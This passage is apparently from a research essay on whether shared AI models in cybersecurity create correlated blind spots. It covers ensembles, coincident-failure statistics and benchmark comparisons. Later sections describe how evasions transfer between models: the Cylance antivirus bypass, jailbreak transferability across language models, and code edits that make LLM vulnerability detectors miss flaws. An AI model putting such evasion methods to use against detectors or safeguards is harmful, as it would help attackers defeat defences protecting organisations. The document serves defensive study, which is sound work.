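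The example gives every model the same chance of wholesale evasion, although a larger customer base attracts attackers and pays for better security. If the five models stay at 5% and there is one campaign a year, A loses its lead when the single model's chance exceeds 7%, even at equal cost per breach. With twelve campaigns a year, that chance would have to exceed 29%.

Fast repair could change the result more than any of these adjustments. An attacker who reaches 50 organisations an hour needs four hours to breach 200 and twenty hours to breach a thousand. If the provider notices the evasion and repairs the model within four hours, the attacker breaches at most 200 organisations under A, the same number as in one group under B. A's yearly average, with one ordinary campaign, then falls from 60 breaches to 20, while B's stays at 80. If nobody notices for twenty hours, the attacker breaches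 all thousand organisations before the repair begins.

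## The case for a common service with variety built in

Under a third option, C, all thousand organisations subscribe to one service that runs all five of option B's models. People who hold the third position want something like this because they think one provider can offer both quality and variety.

### One service that contains the alternatives

Hedden and Raghavan make the general argument for option C in two steps. First, a single service can copy a mixed population exactly. If it sends each group's traffic to the model that group would have used under option B, every organisation gets the same verdicts as under B, and the same attacks get through.

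Second, the service can often do better than a copy of a mixed population, because it can use every algorithm for every decision, while each decision in a mixed population uses only one. The paper tests this in simulations of hiring, with 1,000 candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Employers see estimates of that quality, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version all employers share a single estimate, in another each has its own, and in a third they share the average of all the individual estimates. The third version is an ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several models or checks into one decision.

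The ensemble selected the best candidates, the mixed population came close behind, and the single shared estimate came last. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their standard deviation by √*n*, so with 25 employers the error would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The result supports a shared service only if it contains many algorithms.

To have an advantage over a mixed population, the common service needs all the information that the separate algorithms would have used, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting it may be too expensive. An email filter and a network traffic monitor, for example, collect different data. The algorithms must also make different errors, and the rule for combining their outputs must suit those errors. Averaging works well when errors are small and evenly spread but can work badly when a few are enormous.

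### What changes when someone is attacking

The simulated errors are random, but an attacker can test the whole package and look for an attack that its combined verdict misses. If an evasion defeats some of the five models, it breaches those models' customers under B, while the result under C depends on the rule for combining the models' verdicts.

| Models the evasion defeats | Breaches under B | Breaches under C if three flags block an attack | Breaches under C if one flag blocks an attack |
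|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A majority rule protects everyone against narrow evasions but makes broad ones worse. Blocking a file whenever any one model flags it never does worse than B in this table, but it causes more false alarms. If each of the five models flags a different 1% of harmless files, the service blocks 5% of them.

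Hedden and Raghavan suggest that averaging scores would discourage people from gaming a single algorithm. Suppose a security service averages suspicion scores from five models and blocks anything above 50 out of 100. If all five models score an attack at 90, an attacker who gets one model's score down to zero lowers the average only to 72. To get the average below 50, the attacker would have to do the same to three models.

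None of this protects against a takeover of the service itself, because C can copy B's verdicts but not the separation between B's five companies. Suppose each operator independently has a 2% chance each year of an intruder taking over its update channel. Under C, that is a 2% chance of losing all thousand organisations. Under B, there is about a 10% chance of losing at least one group of 200, but almost no chance of losing all five. The average loss is 20 organisations a year in both cases.

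Microsoft already sells a flaw-finding system that is close to a common service with variety built in. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the system, MDASH, in which more than 100 specialised AI agents, running on several models, look for flaws, debate them and try to prove that an attacker could use them. Microsoft reports that MDASH helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows and, in a separate test, found all 21 planted flaws without a false alarm. Those results don't show how much the mixture of models contributed.

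Microsoft designed MDASH to work with different models. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft expects such tools to depend less on the power of any one model than on the software that coordinates the models. If so, that software becomes the part all customers share. A fault that makes it discard a genuine finding would affect every customer, whichever model made the finding.

### Birman and Schneider's standard system

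The idea of combining a common system with deliberate variety is older than these products. In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, and its chief information officer's staff asked for a workshop on the risks. Birman and Schneider reported the findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), then argued for this combination in their 2009 article.

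Their report divides attacks into three classes, and uniformity affects each differently.

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes that administrators or users make when they set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can design one setup carefully and lock it. If every machine is different, somebody will probably have set up at least one of them badly.
- Technology attacks exploit errors that programmers left in the software. Uniformity makes these worse, because every machine has the same error.
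- Trust attacks exploit one machine's trust in another. Variety can make these worse. If the machines in a group trust each other, an attacker can break into whichever kind is weakest and use it to reach the rest.

The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, although they had no data to confirm it. They therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with the standard desktop. Since attackers would then turn to technology attacks, the participants also advised it to adopt software with artificial diversity, which is automatically varied so that each copy is different but does the same thing. Windows Vista, for instance, put parts of the operating system at random places in memory. An attack that relies on the wrong locations will usually crash the program instead of taking it over.

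The workshop report lists several limits of artificial diversity. The protection is only probable, and a crash is still a failure if a military system has to keep running. Nobody had a good way to measure how diverse a system was. Artificial diversity also doesn't stop trust attacks, so the report recommended limiting what machines in the same group can do to each other.

The argument about configuration applies well to AI defence, because a small company is safer with settings that experts chose than with settings it guessed at. The argument about technology attacks is harder to apply. Rearranging a program's memory works because it changes details the attacker relies on without changing the program's behaviour, but a model's blind spot is part of its behaviour. To remove it from some copies, the provider has to make copies that reach different verdicts, and if two copies disagree about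 whether a file is malicious, one of them is wrong.

### Three places to put variety

Defenders can introduce variety between organisations, inside one service, or between copies of the same service.

Variety between organisations means that different organisations buy unrelated products, as under B. The main problem is finding enough unrelated products. Bradner (2004), discussing operating systems, estimated that an organisation using ten unrelated vendors would expose only about 10% of its machines to any one attack, but doubted that anyone could find more than three such vendors.

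Variety inside one service means that several different models examine the same item, as under C. *N-Variant Systems* (2006), a paper on protecting ordinary software, explains one advantage. Randomised copies of a program rely on keeping secret how each one differs, so an attacker who learns how a copy differs can defeat it. The paper instead proposes running several variants in a single system, whose protection doesn't depend on a secret.

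Variety between copies, or per-deployment variation, gives every customer the same service but deliberately makes each copy different, for example in its settings, training data or random choices. This form of variety is the closest to Birman and Schneider's proposal.

| Place | Evasion | Takeover of the defence | Outage or bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between organisations | Limits the damage to one product's customers, if the products have different blind spots | Limits the damage to one supplier's customers | Other suppliers' customers keep their protection |
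| Inside one service | The attack must get past the combined verdict | Helps if an intruder controls one model, but not if the intruder controls the service | The service can survive the loss of one model, but not of its operator |
| Between copies | An evasion may fail on some copies | Little help if one update channel reaches every copy | May limit a fault to certain settings, but all copies stop if they need the same provider |

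Only variety between organisations helps with all three kinds of failure, and a single provider can't sell it. Variety can also be built in at more than one place. For example, a hospital could use a service that contains several models and keep a simpler backup from another company for when that service stops working.

### Whether one supplier can make models that fail separately

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a supplier can use one set of training data to produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same item. Their answer depends on where the errors come from.

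Some errors come from random choices made during training. In that case, training again on the same data with new random choices can help. Let *q* be the chance that one model gets an item wrong, which must be below one half. Let ρ be the largest chance that the same random choices, applied to two separate sets of data, produce models that disagree about an item. The chance that all *k* models get the item wrong is then at most

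(2*q* + √ρ)^*k*,

and this limit holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the sets of data the supplier might have collected. With *q* = 5%, ρ = 1% and five models, the limit is about 0.03%, and it holds at least 90% of the time.

Other errors come from gaps in the data, which new random choices can't fill. Suppose one type of attack makes up 1 in 10,000 examples. A random sample of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of having none of that type. If it has none, every model trained on it may miss the attack. Reducing the chance of having none to below 1 in 1,000 takes about seven times as much data.

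The supplier could also train each model on a separate part of its data. Each model would usually be weaker, but Cohen and colleagues find that two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on everything and used twice. Their results cover simplified yes-or-no classifiers, not foundation models, and assume that nobody is choosing items to cause errors. An attacker would look for items that the models consistently get wrong, so copies that differ only in their random choices may give the least protection against the items an attacker is most likely to use.

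### Objections from both sides

People who fear monoculture suspect that much of this variety would be cosmetic. In *The Evolution of Security*, Geer (2007) used honeybees as his model of useful variety. A queen mates with about 12 males, so her workers differ genetically even though they communicate through the same chemical signals. In an experiment he cites, colonies with many fathers became infected as often as colonies with one, but resisted the effects of disease much better.

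This is close to the third position, since the bees share a system. But the bees differ genetically, whereas many of the agents in a product such as MDASH may share a foundation model. MDASH also includes distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones.

Supporters of uniform protection object to the cost of variety, and Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, came to share some of their doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monoculture dangerous, but argued that one system configured by experts is much safer than two configured by less skilled people. He also thought that two systems gave little more variety than one, and that a mixed network could be less secure because attackers can choose its weakest part.

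A common service partly addresses this, because the provider's experts can configure all the models for everyone. Whether attackers can target the weakest model depends on how the service combines the models' decisions. With the five models that miss 1% to 5% of attacks, the service misses at most 1% if an item needs approval from all of them. If approval from any one is enough and their misses are independent, it misses about 14%, far more than the 1% missed by the best model alone.

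Differences between copies also make repairs harder. A provider with a thousand variants may have to check that a repair works on each one before sending it out. Identical copies can also watch for attacks and warn each other, as Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose in *Application Communities*. A warning from one copy is most useful when the rest have the same weakness.

Running several models also costs more than running one. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) announced in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that adding Microsoft's own security model to MDASH gave top performance at half the cost of leading models. Cheaper models could make it affordable for several to examine the same code. But if a provider saves money by giving most of the work to its cheapest model, the service will have less variety than its list of models suggests.

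## Whether different models miss the same attacks

Splitting organisations among five models, or running all five inside one service, helps only if the models miss different attacks. The examples so far have assumed that they do. But errors can coincide even when nobody has designed an attack to deceive a model, and research on these ordinary errors long predates language models.

### Why separate failures coincide

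In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical model showing that shared mistakes aren't necessarily rare when separate teams write programs to the same specification. Engineers had expected them to be rare, and hoped to make systems reliable by running several such programs side by side.

Give every case *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), which is the chance that a program fails on it, averaged over all the programs the teams might have written. Two programs written separately then both fail on that case with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all cases, the chance that both fail is

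(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the variance in difficulty across cases. Unless every case is equally difficult, that variance is above zero, and joint failures are more common than the product of the two rates.

Suppose two detectors face 900 easy attacks and 100 hard ones. Each detector has a 1% chance of missing an easy attack and a 40% chance of missing a hard one. On average, each misses 49 attacks (9 easy and 40 hard), or 4.9%. Both miss about 16 of the same attacks, nearly all of them hard, whereas multiplying 4.9% by itself would give only 2.4.

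The two detectors in this example share no code, training data or supplier, so changing suppliers wouldn't reduce the overlap. A second detector is still worth having, because 16 attacks would get past two separate detectors, while all 49 would get through if the customer ran the same detector twice and it gave the same verdicts. People debating monoculture should therefore compare a shared model with real alternatives, whose failures are already correlated, rather than with textbook defences that are assumed to fail independently.

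### A ratio for shared blind spots

Ghanem's formula for flaws that escape both the model writing the code and the model reviewing it includes a covariance for the same reason. He turns the formula into something a tester can measure, the coincident-failure ratio:

*R* = share of tasks that end with an undetected flaw ÷ (writer's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate).

The tester has to measure the reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted without using the writer. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. In the earlier example, one task in ten was hard for both models, each model had a failure rate of 10%, and 3.25% of tasks ended with an undetected flaw, so *R* is 3.25. Put another way, the reviewer misses 32.5% of the writer's flaws but only 10% of flaws planted evenly across all tasks. For the two detectors above, the equivalent ratio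 is about 6.7.

The ratio applies to one writer and one reviewer, so a reviewer can be independent of one writer and closely correlated with another. Ghanem uses this to criticise verification standards such as IEEE 1012, which treats a reviewer as independent if it is separate from the developer in its technical work, management and finances. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the model's verdict before forming a view.

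A ratio below 1 is also possible. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that programs built by deliberately different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because problems that are hard for one method may be easy for another.

Suppose one detector reads a program's code and another watches what the program does when it runs. Each still misses 40% of the 100 attacks that are hard for it and 1% of the other 900, but the attacks that are hard for one are easy for the other. Each detector misses 49 attacks, as before, but they both miss fewer than one of the 1,000 attacks on average. The ratio of shared misses to the number expected if the misses were independent is about 0.37.

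Combining methods may catch more attacks if the methods have different weaknesses, but two language models trained on much the same public code may not. According to Ghanem, models from different vendors differ in how they were trained and perhaps in which earlier model they came from, but usually not in the underlying data. He expects more from tools that work in a different way, such as programs that check code against fixed rules, although these help only with the kinds of flaw they cover.

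### Programs by students and by AI agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without talking to each other. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version passed 200 screening tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, mostly because different students had made the same few mistakes in geometry.

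In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five coding systems such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original 200 tests.

At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main cause was again a geometry error. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions measured the circle through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points lie nearly in a line.

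Using another company's coding system didn't reduce shared failures much. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of these pairs when they came from the same coding system, and in 55% when they came from different systems.

Combining programs still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

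Much of that improvement comes from one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures, while the other 47 programs averaged about 173 each. Voting is good at overruling a program that is wrong on its own, but it helps much less when many programs share a mistake. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

The result also gives some support to using one good model rather than several uneven ones. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed on any of the million inputs, so a customer who had used only Codex would have done better than one who mixed suppliers. But the customer would have had to know to choose Codex in advance, and the 200 screening tests could not have shown this because all 48 programs passed them.

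Ron and colleagues tested a single specification, generated one program for each combination and studied coding mistakes. But their models are much newer than those in most of the security research, so the experiment is good evidence that recent models from competing companies can still share a misconception.

### Shared errors on general questions

Two studies from 2025 compared far more models, mostly on general knowledge and reasoning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, examined over 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

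Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This matters for security because vendors want the most accurate models.

The 60% figure measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't mean that they miss the same attacks 60% of the time. A detector that misses an attack can give only one wrong answer, that the item is harmless, so two detectors that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer. A defender needs to know how often the second model fails when the first one does.

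*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, measures how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The study found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, which is a concern when one model checks another's work.

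Better models can make joint failures rarer even as their errors become more alike. Suppose the two detectors in the first example improve, so that they miss none of the easy attacks and only 20% of the hard ones. Each now misses 20 attacks in a thousand instead of 49, and the number missed by both falls from 16 to 4. Independent detectors with the same miss rate would both miss only 0.4, so joint misses are now 10 times what independence would predict, up from 6.7 times. The errors are more alike because the detectors now miss only hard attacks, but the customer is much safer because fewer attacks get past both.

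The second detector even catches a larger share of what the first one misses, 80% instead of 67%, although an independent one would catch 98%. So the trend that Goel, Strüber and colleagues found is a reason to expect less from a second model than its accuracy alone would suggest, but it doesn't mean that two good models are worse than two poor ones.

### Security tests that seem to disagree

Few public tests compare models on the same security task case by case, and those that do have reached different conclusions.

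Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026), in *QuiLL*, gave five models 15 known flaws from open-source programs, along with the repaired versions of the same code. Nearly all the models found and correctly explained certain flaws, but none did so for several others. The study concludes that the models overlap significantly and suggests that the models' training data lacks variety. The five were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three small models that can run on an ordinary graphics card, all weak by current standards. Even the best gave a correct verdict with a correct reason only about a third of the time.

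In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Degiovanni and two colleagues (2025) also found heavy overlap in which flaws different models could repair. They gave 14 models one attempt each at fixing 15 real flaws in Java programs and 41 artificial ones, made by altering repaired code to bring the original flaw back. Together the models fixed eight of the real flaws, and the best model alone fixed seven. They concluded that combining these models would bring little benefit.

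Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 13 systems on 230 real flaws in programs written in Go, JavaScript and Python. Between them, the systems fixed 98 of the flaws, but the best system fixed only 53. Only five flaws were fixed by all 13 systems, and another 15 were fixed by just one. They describe the systems as strongly complementary and recommend combining them.

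*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examined false alarms from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models used records of activity on Windows and Linux computers to decide whether an alert was real and to find signs that an intruder had moved between machines, arranged to keep access or copied data out. When the records were in a condensed format, 350 different false alarms were each raised by only one or two models, and 19 by four or more. The study suggests that agreement between models could help filter out false alarms.

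### Why the conclusions differ

The two patching studies disagree less than they appear to, because they judge their results against different standards. Wei and colleagues compare all the systems together with the best one, which patched 53 flaws, far fewer than the 98 patched by at least one system. But the systems' failures also overlap far more than chance would predict. If the 13 systems had failed independently, at their actual success rates, all of them would have failed on about 16 of the 230 flaws (7%), but they all failed on 132.

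| Test | Flaws | Fixed by the best system | Fixed by at least one system | Expected if systems were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 13 systems | 230 | 53 | 98 | 214 |
| Garg and Degiovanni, 14 models, real flaws | 15 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Garg and Degiovanni, 14 models, artificial flaws | 41 | 8 | 10 | 27 |

In all three rows, the combined systems fix more flaws than the best single system, but fewer than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this when some flaws are hard for every system. Wei and colleagues found direct evidence of such difficulty. Their systems fixed 32.5% of flaws that needed a change of five lines or fewer, but only 7.7% of those that needed more than 20 lines.

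Counting the flaws that only one model can fix is a particularly poor guide to whether models share blind spots, because the count depends on which models are tested. Eight of the 14 models that Garg and Degiovanni tested are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If one of these versions can fix a flaw, another often can too, so very few fixes can be unique to one of them. If the study had included only one of the eight, more of that model's fixes might have been unique.

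The models also shared a small number of false alarms, but far more than chance would produce. In alert sorting on one set of records, the two Gemini models flagged about 80% of the harmless sections, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 8%. If the five models had raised these alarms independently, four or more would have flagged the same section about three times. Anand and colleagues found 14 such sections. In the other tasks, the models chose from some 60,000 lines of harmless activity, so there was almost no chance that four of them would independently pick the same line, yet this happened five times. In 18 of these 19 widely shared false alarms, the models had relied heavily on suspicious-sounding names of files, programs or scheduled tasks.

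Models that share few false alarms may still miss many of the same attacks. Harmless activity is plentiful and can look odd in many ways, so models can easily differ in which of it they flag. But an attack may have only one clue that gives it away, and every model that overlooks that clue misses the attack. Anand and colleagues did not measure how often models miss the same attacks. They explain that a missed attack is hard to study because the model typically reports nothing.

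A repair can fail because of a small slip, such as a mismatched quotation mark, even when the model has diagnosed the flaw correctly. Such slips probably vary from one system to the next, which would make the systems look complementary. A vote between detectors wouldn't benefit from this variety, because a detector doesn't have to write code that compiles.

Some shared failures come from the test rather than the models. Fixing one flaw that all 14 models failed on required upgrading a software library, but Garg and Degiovanni had shown the models only a single function. Similarly, two security products that receive the same incomplete logs will both miss an attack that left its traces elsewhere, even if their models are completely different.

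Shared successes can also mislead. These tests used published flaws, and the models may have seen some of them, with their repairs, during training. Several models could then do well on the same famous cases because they remember them, and their results would be weak evidence of how they would do on a flaw that nobody has found before.

### The same model can disagree with itself

Both studies that found variety also have results that make it harder to attribute that variety to the models. The three best systems in the patching test by Wei and colleagues all used Gemini 2.5. One was the model alone, and the other two were agents that could search the code and run tests. The model alone fixed ten flaws that neither agent could, and one agent fixed nine that the other two systems could not.

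In the investigation study, Anand and colleagues gave the models some of the same activity in both raw and condensed formats. The models raised 75 false alarms on these records, and only one of the 75 appeared in both formats. Changing the format changed almost all of the errors, even though the models and the events were the same.

These results support the idea that two products can behave differently even if they share a foundation model, which was only a guess when the evidence came from a test of AI attackers. They also weaken the case for buying a second model, because if a different format or harness changes the errors this much, defenders may get some of the benefit of variety while keeping the same model.

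More attempts can also substitute for more models. When Wei and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 try again after seeing which tests its repair had failed, it fixed 134 flaws after ten rounds, more than all 13 systems combined had fixed with one attempt each. But this works only when a test can show whether the answer is right. Someone repairing a known flaw can usually write such a test, but there is no test for whether a detector has missed an attack that nobody knows about.

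### What a test of current products would need

All the models in the four security tests date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests covers a commercial defensive product as customers use it. The overlap in missed attacks between a product that runs on Mythos and one that runs on GPT-5.6 Cyber, for example, could be higher or lower than any figure here.

As a useful first step, other researchers could count how many attacks all five models missed in the outputs that Anand and colleagues have published, which would take little work. The paper's summary figures don't give this number. In one set of records, an intruder moved between machines 19 times, and the models found 3, 7, 1, 1 and 6 of these moves. All five models therefore missed at least 1 move and at most 12. If their misses were independent, all five would be expected to miss about six of the same moves.

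A proper test of current products would use attacks and flaws discovered after the models' training ended, mixed with harmless items. The testers would need each product's verdict on every item, because a vendor's average detection rate can't show whether two products fail on the same items. They would also have to set the products to similar false-alarm rates, because a detector that flags nearly everything will seem to have no blind spots. In one of the alert-sorting tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all five attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 harmless sections.

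The most informative part would be a set of comparisons:

- the same product on the same items twice, to see how much of the difference is luck;
- two products built on the same model, such as the CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks offerings that both use Opus;
- two products built on different companies' models;
- a product built on a language model and a tool that works by fixed rules.

The test would have to be far larger than the existing ones. Suppose each of two products misses 1% of attacks. In a test of 10,000 attacks, each would miss about 100. If their misses were independent, about one attack would get past both products. A coincident-failure ratio of 7 would raise that to about seven, and identical blind spots would raise it to about 100. With the 15 flaws that some of these studies used, even identical products would probably have no misses to compare.

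Organisations would have a strong reason to care which model their vendor uses if two products that each missed 100 attacks shared 90 of those misses when they ran on the same model but only seven when they ran on different models. If the figures were 30 and 25, the choice of model would hardly matter, and a buyer looking for variety would do better to add a different kind of tool.

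## Whether one evasion works against many defenders

The attacks used in the tests so far were not designed to deceive a model. An attacker who studies one defensive model can design an evasion for it, and the damage depends on how many other defenders the same evasion fools.

Whether an evasion that fools one defender also fools others depends on how much their systems have in common. If two customers run the same product with the same settings, an evasion that fools one should fool the other, apart from any randomness in the model's answers. Other customers may use different products built on the same model, as customers of CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto Networks' Opus services do, or products built on different models. The evidence is thinnest for different products built on the same model, although the partner lists suggest this arrangement is common.

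### One bypass for a whole product

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced a "universal bypass" of CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used machine learning to judge files. Skylight's researchers had altered known malicious files so that the product classified most of them as harmless.

The researchers tested the bypass on 384 files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a success rate of over 83%. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers' own figures, which were close to 90% of the 384 files and all of that May's ten most common types of malware. The bypass worked only half the time in Cylance's internal tests, according to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a centre that coordinates reports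 of software flaws. CERT/CC thought an attacker would need little effort at either the researchers' rate or Cylance's.

Skylight published without warning the vendor. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances and that the product had other protections. Within three days the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' machines in the next few days. It added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

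The company then asked SE Labs, a testing firm, to check the repair. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product caught every altered file. CERT/CC was less confident about the long term and expected the remaining features to let attackers use similar tricks.

This case supports both sides of the monoculture debate. The same alteration threatened every customer, but the vendor could send a single repair to all those whose software connected to it. In those three days, though, an attacker able to reach 50 organisations an hour could have reached 3,600. The vendor also learned of the bypass from a public announcement, whereas a criminal would have kept it secret.

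The case provides no evidence that the bypass works on other vendors' products. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, notes that Skylight had not tried its method on Symantec, CrowdStrike or Darktrace, and suggests it might fail there because those products relied less on AI. Skylight believed that other AI-based products had the same type of weakness.

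### Why an evasion can fool a model it wasn't made for

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that inputs designed to fool one model often fooled others, even ones trained on different data. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues later found that an input that fooled a stand-in for a model would probably fool the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises both results. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), such inputs also transfer between models that use different learning techniques, and even between models that do different tasks. But *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments in which transfer did not occur.

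Detectors may be especially vulnerable to evasions that work across models. The 2020 survey describes work by Liu and colleagues, who found that inputs that make one model give any wrong answer easily fool other models too, while inputs that make it give one particular wrong answer rarely produce that answer in others. A detector's only wrong answer about an attack is "harmless", so the difficulty of getting other models to give a particular wrong answer does not apply.

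The simplest explanation for why one evasion can fool several models is that models trained on similar data learn similar clues. Suppose two companies' email filters both learn that polite, well-spelled messages are rarely phishing. A polite, well-spelled phishing message may fool both, even if the companies share no code. Models can also share a weakness because they were built from the same earlier model, or because one was trained on the other's outputs.

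Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made part of this explanation exact. A model's loss is a number that rises as its answer moves further from the truth. If an attacker makes a small change of size ε that is ideal for fooling a stand-in, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε × *S* × *R*,

where *S* is the target's own sensitivity to small changes, and *R* measures how closely the most damaging change for the stand-in matches the most damaging change for the target. If the two changes point in the same direction, *R* is 1, and if they are unrelated it is 0. An evasion that would raise the target's loss by 10 if designed for it would raise it by 8 when *R* is 0.8.

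A provider can therefore reduce transfer by making its model less sensitive, which lowers *S*, and defenders can reduce it by choosing models whose weaknesses point in different directions, which lowers *R*. People who favour uniform protection rely mostly on lowering *S*, and people who favour variety rely mostly on lowering *R*. Halving either has the same effect in this formula, which is only accurate for small changes.

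Demontis and colleagues also found that an evasion transfers less well if it exploits a quirk of the stand-in's training data. They tested their account on handwritten digits and on Android apps, using about 5,000 malicious apps and 120,000 legitimate ones. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool with altered digits but much harder to fool with altered malware. The malware evasions changed only a few features of each app, so they were unlikely to affect all the trees. How well a model resists transfer can therefore depend on what an attacker can change.

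For language models, the best evidence about causes comes from jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from three families on 10,329 jailbreaks. They measured how similar two models were by recording each model's internal representations of 10,000 harmless prompts and listing every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. If the two models' lists for a prompt share 60 neighbours, the lists contain 140 different prompts in total, and the similarity is 60/140, or 43%.

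Among the pairs of models with the most similar internal representations, a jailbreak's strength against one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so different representations do not guarantee safety. Angell and colleagues measured how well success on one model predicted success on the other, not the share of jailbreaks that transfer.

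The researchers then trained models to imitate models from other families, using the other models' answers to harmless requests. Each imitator became more similar to the model it imitated, and jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on that model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also suggests that a developer can make its model's weaknesses more like a competitor's without copying any harmful answers.

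*AnchorRep* (2026) trains a model to keep its internal representations away from the shared ones, which may make attacks transfer less. On one older open-weight model, attack text written for one harmful request worked on other requests 51.3% of the time before the training and 1.8% after. These figures measure reuse across requests to a single model, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer between models.

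### Transfer in code review

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) ran the test closest to a real defensive job. They collected 5,000 vulnerable code samples and designed five kinds of edit that left the flaw in place. They optimised the edits on one open-weight Qwen model, then used them unchanged against six other models acting as flaw detectors.

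| Detector | Flaws caught before editing | Catches lost to the best single kind of edit | Catches lost to at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 31% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22% | 99% | 99% |
| CodeAstra | 69% | 79% | 95% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 28% | 44% |

The edits defeated Llama, which comes from a different developer, as thoroughly as they defeated the larger Qwen model, so they did not depend on the models having a common ancestry. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the OpenAI models, lost far fewer detections than GPT-4o, which fits the view that a better shared model can be harder to evade.

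The last column is the least realistic, because an attacker usually submits one version of the code and doesn't know which kind of edit will work. Against GPT-5-mini, a single kind of edit succeeded between 11% and 28% of the time. Even these low rates could be profitable for a criminal. In the earlier example with ten models, an evasion cost $100,000 and each of the thousand organisations yielded $500. If an evasion made for one model has a 28% chance of working on each of the others, it reaches 352 organisations on average, for a profit of $76,000. At 11%, the attacker roughly breaks even.

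Some of these losses aren't transfer in the strict sense. For one kind of edit, Sun and colleagues found that random versions, designed for no particular model, made the detectors miss 7% to 30% of what they had previously caught. Versions designed on the Qwen model made them miss 1% to 35%, a similar range. For another kind, the random versions succeeded 13% of the time and the designed ones 92%. The detectors shared weaknesses that an attacker could exploit deliberately, but they were also generally unstable, so almost any edit could make them miss something.

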